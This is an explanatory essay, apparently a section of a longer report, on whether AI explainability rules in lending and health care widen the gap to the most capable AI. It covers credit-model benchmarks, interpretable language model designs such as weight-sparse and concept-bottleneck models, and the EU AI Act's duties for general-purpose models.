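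Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that a charge equal to the harm also fails when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe. Suppose a product has a 5 percent chance of doing €20 million of harm, so the expected harm is €1 million. A developer who puts the chance at 1 percent expects to pay only €200,000, and will release the product even if it earns just €500,000.

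If the regulator charged five times the harm, a developer with the correct estimate would expect to pay €5 million and might abandon a product that earns €2 million, twice its likely harm. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator first decide whether a product needs a limited trial, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. A trial limits the number of people harmed, but for a credit model it could take as long as the loans take to go bad.

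A regulator can also penalize complexity. Zhang suggests that firms with more complex models could face a higher chance of enforcement, which would work like a tax on black boxes. The public would collect fines from firms that kept their black boxes and were caught, whereas a ban would raise no money. But customers would still have no explanation, and anyone the model had wrongly refused would get nothing from the fine unless the law also compensated them.

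## Do these rules widen the gap between regulated uses and the most capable AI?

These rules probably widen the gap only a little for tables of credit data. The newest models predict slightly better than boosted trees, and much of what determines whether someone repays isn't in the data. For text, images and work with many steps, the gap could grow with each generation of AI, because no model that a person can fully follow does those tasks well. Explanation rules cause only part of either gap, and nobody appears to have measured how much.

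### Exclusion, delay and use around the decision

The capability gap for a task is the difference in performance between the best available AI system and the one in regulated use. A rule can exclude a class of models or delay their approval. It can also lead firms to use capable AI only for supporting work, such as reading documents or proposing variables, while a simple model makes the decision.

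If the most capable AI improves steadily, delaying its use keeps the gap constant, while excluding it widens the gap when interpretable models improve more slowly. Suppose the best system handles 50 percent of complicated insurance claims correctly and improves by 10 percentage points a year. An insurer that waits two years for approval is always 20 points behind. Another insurer is allowed to use only interpretable models, which start at 48 percent and improve by 2 points a year. It is 2 points behind at first, 18 points after two years and 34 after four.

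When a simple model makes the decision and firms use capable AI to support it, the size of the gap depends on how much of the AI's work the simple model can use. A scorecard can include a missed rent payment that an AI system found in a bank statement, but not a vague impression that the applicant's finances look unstable.

Firms also fall behind for reasons unrelated to explanation rules, such as old computer systems or fear of errors. A bank that would keep its scorecard anyway loses nothing because of the rule. None of the main credit and AI laws excludes black-box models, so slow approval and cautious use are likelier causes of the gap in credit.

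### Credit data

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The foundation model TabPFN-3 performed best, with an average AUC of 0.764. CatBoost, the best of the boosted trees, reached 0.750, even though the researchers tuned it for each dataset and did not tune TabPFN-3.

A loss of 0.014 would cost a lender about 3 percent of its profit, by the profit formulas used earlier. But the lead isn't certain on every portfolio. Treating differences of less than 0.01 as unimportant, the researchers estimated a 57 percent probability that TabPFN-3 is better than CatBoost and a 43 percent probability that the two are practically equal. They didn't test explainable boosting machines, but these models roughly match boosted trees on credit data, so they probably trail TabPFN-3 by a similar amount.

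The lead depends on how much a lender's data can teach a model:

| Test | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 750 loans | 0.700 | 0.677 |
| 30,000 loans | 0.763 | 0.754 |
| 15 percent of borrowers default | 0.783 | 0.770 |
| 0.25 percent of borrowers default | 0.718 | 0.683 |

TabPFN-3 has already learned from many other tables, so it needs fewer examples. A small lender may lose little by giving up boosted trees, but it might lose more than a large lender would if it can't use a foundation model like TabPFN-3. The evidence is indirect, because Baesens and colleagues took small samples from large datasets and didn't study small lenders.

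Logistic regression was more competitive when defaults were very rare. It trailed TabPFN-3 by 0.067 when 15 percent of borrowers defaulted, but by only 0.029 when 0.25 percent did. At that lower rate, it also slightly beat CatBoost.

The information in the file also limits how well any model can predict default. Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of applicants, and everyone within a group has an identical file. In one group 5 percent will default, and in the other 25 percent. The best possible model ranks the second group as riskier and can't distinguish people within either group, so its AUC is about 0.70. A more capable AI system can't improve on this, because nothing in the files shows who will lose a job or get divorced.

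Nobody knows where that limit lies for real portfolios, and new data can raise it. Baesens and colleagues point to PRAGMA, a model from the financial company Revolut, whose reported gains come from training on customers' transactions and event histories. A lender limited to ten conventional inputs could fall behind a rival that uses such data, even if their methods are equally good.

There are also good reasons for slow approval. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. With that average error, a lender with €1 billion of loans would underestimate its expected losses by about €6.4 million, assuming it loses 45 percent of the amount owed in each default. Lenders can often correct such errors by rescaling the predictions, but a supervisor would want to see that done before a bank used the predictions to set its capital.

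Validation is harder too. The lender feeds its past loans into a fixed network along with the new applications, so each prediction depends on both those loans and the network's earlier training. Baesens and colleagues suggest that banks could share evidence about the network's general behavior to save some work. Each bank would still have to test the network on its own borrowers, and test it again when the supplier changed it. If many banks relied on the same network, they would share its mistakes.

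### Text, images and work with many steps

Many newer uses of AI have no interpretable model to compare with a black box. A scorecard can't read a 60-page set of accounts or draft a loan memo. If a bank can't use a black box for such work, an employee usually has to do it.

The cost of that choice can rise quickly. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Suppose an analyst's memo costs €300, and an AI draft plus an hour of checking costs €80. A bank that may not use the draft forgoes savings of €220 per memo. If later models need less checking and bring the cost down to €40, the bank forgoes €260, although its own process is no worse.

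PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that AI now scores business borrowers and drafts loan memos, often at banks that haven't updated their own rules. Loans to companies fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties, but the report doesn't show that this is why banks use AI there.

A memo can also influence a decision that a person officially makes. If a loan officer accepts 98 of every 100 AI recommendations, the AI is making most of the decisions in practice. The bank gets much of the benefit of a capable model, but its formal explanation may describe only the scorecard or the officer's reasons.

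In health care, studies from 2023 and 2024 found that the language model trained on a hospital's notes and the mammogram network Mirai both beat more interpretable alternatives. Each study measured the gap only once. Given the general progress of AI, it is reasonable to guess that the gap grows with each generation of models, but showing this would require repeating the same hospital test with successive models.

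### Can a capable language model be interpretable by design?

A language model whose workings people could understand would remove much of the conflict. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough recent attempt, which was also the most expensive, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced most of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect one another, to zero during training. In OpenAI's sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. Each part then connects to only a few others, so a person can trace what it does.

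The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed everything the model didn't need. The part that remained was about 16 times smaller than its equivalent in an ordinary model of similar ability. The quotation-mark task needed only nine connections. One part detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a third copies that information to the end.

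Another model had to decide how many brackets would close a list. The researchers found that it averaged a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. They correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A bank examiner would want to predict failures this way, but the researchers spent about a day on each of the three tasks they studied closely.

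The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of equal ability. If an ordinary model's answer costs one cent, a sparse model's costs between $1 and $10. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a factor of 100 to 1,000 equals roughly three to four years of growth. Some uses could tolerate that delay, but only if the method worked at full scale. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones.

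Later work makes the method more useful for research but does not remove this obstacle. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

### A readable last step

The company Guide Labs took a cheaper approach with its language model Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. An ordinary network processes the text, and an added layer then rewrites the result as a sum of concepts, such as "state elections", plus a remainder. The model calculates its score for each possible word from that sum:

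score for a word = named concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

About 33,000 concepts have names from the company's labeling system, and the model learned about 100,000 more on its own. Suppose the word "declined" gets 5 points from named concepts, 2 from learned ones and 1 from the remainder. Concepts then supply 7 of the 8 points, or 87.5 percent, close to the 87.6 percent average that Madsen and colleagues measured. If a concept such as "loan refusals" contributed 3 of those points, a user can see that and reduce its contribution to change the output.

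The user can't see why the network activated that concept, because everything before the added layer is opaque. Steerling-8B is therefore a black box with a readable last step, like the concept bottleneck networks used for X-rays. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls it "not a fully transparent model". The company also advertises that the model can trace its output to its training data. It does this by searching for similar passages, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show which passages caused the output.

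Madsen and colleagues argue that interpretability lowers performance by a small, fixed amount at any scale. They trained models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of computing power. The models with the layer improved faster as computing power increased. The researchers attribute this to the smallest models, in which the huge concept library takes up most of the parameters and hurts performance. The result is encouraging, but it makes the performance loss in large models hard to estimate from small ones.

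The best forecast for Steerling-8B was also slightly too optimistic. The model's error was 0.11 higher than predicted, which means it gave the correct word roughly 10 percent less probability.

Guide Labs compared the model with open models of similar size on seven standard tests:

| Model | Training compute | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 |
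| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 |

LLaDA is perhaps the closest match to the interpretable model, because both fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. LLaDA scored 10 points higher, but it used about twice the computing. The two were also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from interpretability.

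All of these models are tiny by current standards. Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 6,600 times as many. At fivefold growth in training compute a year, that is a lag of about five and a half years. Much of the lag reflects a small company's budget rather than the cost of interpretability, but it also means nobody has tested the fixed-cost claim anywhere near the scale of the leading models.

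### Do the concepts mean what their names say?

A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match labeled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The design partly addresses this because the concepts are terms in the sum that gives each word its score, so removing a large term must change the score.

A concept that affects the output can still have a misleading name. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the part of a network that predicts a concept may also carry other information. For example, a unit called "stable employment" might also encode an applicant's age. A reviewer would then see a harmless name while the model used a characteristic the law restricts.

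A model that sorts text shows how this might happen. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each category, such as "poor sound" for negative film reviews. They used software to score how closely each text matched each concept, then trained a language model to reproduce those scores and choose the category from a weighted sum of them.

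| Task | Black box | Concept model, original scores | Concept model, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| News topics | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

Interpretability may reduce accuracy by more than the very small amount the last column suggests, because the correction used the right answers in the training data. It set a concept to zero in every text outside that concept's category, so a positive review that complains about the sound would get a zero for "poor sound". The model may then learn to treat "poor sound" partly as another name for "negative review", which helps accuracy but makes the explanation less true. If so, the drop of 1 to 5 points before the correction is a better estimate of the accuracy lost when concepts keep their stated meaning.

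The models were also small, and sorting reviews is much easier than writing a loan memo. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) surveyed such designs in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* and found that researchers had tested most of them only at small or moderate scale. They also note that there is no agreed way to measure interpretability, so a regulator that required it would first have to choose a measure.

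### What the AI Act asks of general-purpose models

The AI Act doesn't require general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to be interpretable. Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 has required their developers to keep technical documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers must also give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

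Article 55 adds duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them (including with deliberate attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Grok 4 was trained with about 50 times that many operations. Steerling-8B was trained with about 1/130 of the threshold, which is also just under the 10²³ operations that the European Commission uses as a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose.

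Of these rules, the documentation duty comes closest to requiring interpretability. Developers must describe the model's design, the reasons for their main choices, what the model optimizes and, where applicable, the relevance of its parameters. A developer can explain all of this in general terms without knowing why the model gave a particular answer. The public gets even less information. Several developers published too little for Epoch AI to estimate their models' training compute directly, so it inferred the figure from test scores.

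The stricter duties depend on how a company uses a model. A bank that turns a general-purpose system into a credit scorer for consumers becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. From December 2027, the bank, not the developer, must make sure its staff can interpret the output. The developer knows far more about the model but owes the bank only documentation. A large customer can demand better explanations in its contract, but a small lender will probably have to accept what the developer offers or keep using its existing scorecard.

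### Using capable AI to build interpretable models

Capable AI can also narrow the gap by making interpretable models cheaper to build. The main expense of a concept bottleneck model is often paying experts to label the training examples. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) describes how language models can label them instead. Because these labels are sometimes wrong, the method estimates how reliable each one is and accounts for that in training.

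Even AI labeling can take a lot of computing time on large datasets. Asking a language model about each of 476 concepts in 560,000 texts would take about 267 million requests. Sun and colleagues instead used a smaller model to measure how similar each text is to a concept. This took 1.6 hours on their largest datasets, while a language model took 8.8 hours to label only 1,000 texts per dataset.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the fixed list of concepts with ordinary language. A large model describes an image in several captions, and a separate classifier classifies the image from the captions alone. A doctor could check whether a caption correctly describes a scan, but not why the large model wrote it. *Chat-CBM* (2025) keeps named concepts but lets a language model make the final decision from them. This adds flexibility, but the final decision is now the opaque step.

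A lender could apply the first of these ideas to bank statements. For example, a language model could read an applicant's statements and report two missed rent payments, and a scorecard could add a point for each. If the applicant made one of those payments from another account, they can see the mistake and send proof. With a black-box score based on the same statements, the missed payment might never appear in the reasons. The lender can't use patterns that have no name under this approach, because the scorecard includes only facts that people can check.

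No study described here measures how much of the gap this would close in lending or medicine. It seems most promising where experts already agree on what matters and most of the work is finding it in long documents. It would help less with tasks such as predicting cancer years ahead, where experts may not yet have names for the useful signs.

### Where will the research go?

Rules could encourage researchers to build better interpretable models, because firms that must explain their decisions would pay for them. Baesens and colleagues cite several new interpretable methods for credit that sacrifice little accuracy, so research is active in at least one heavily regulated field. But that research might exist even without the rules, since banks also want models they can correct.

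Most current rules give developers only a weak reason to develop interpretable models, because a bank can usually comply more cheaply by adding an explanation tool to an ordinary model. That reason would be stronger if supervisors approved interpretable models faster or stopped accepting explanations that fail an accuracy test.

Investment may instead go to uses that no explanation rule covers, and current spending fits this forecast. The largest AI data center known to Epoch AI cost about $35 billion to build, and the general-purpose models trained in such centers face no interpretability requirement. Baesens and colleagues also describe financial technology companies that take advantage of lighter regulation to compete with banks using advanced AI.

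But the companies building the largest models would probably spend most of that money with or without rules on credit and health care, because millions of people also use the same models to write software and answer questions. The spending therefore doesn't show that the rules pushed investment toward those models. A better test would compare investment in similar uses in two countries, before and after a rule took effect in only one of them.

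On present evidence, rules that accept post-hoc explanations will probably have little effect on research in either direction. A strict interpretability requirement would have more effect because it would create a market for interpretable models, but it would also keep the best systems out of regulated work until interpretable models matched their performance.

If the gap grows, patients could lose the most, because a missed finding on a scan can shorten their lives by years. Borrowers could also lose if the best evidence of their creditworthiness is in documents or transactions rather than a credit file. Small lenders and hospitals would find it hardest to catch up because they would have to pay to validate each new model. Some of the lenders' customers would move to less regulated firms with better models, where loans might be cheaper but applicants would be less likely to find out why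 they were refused.
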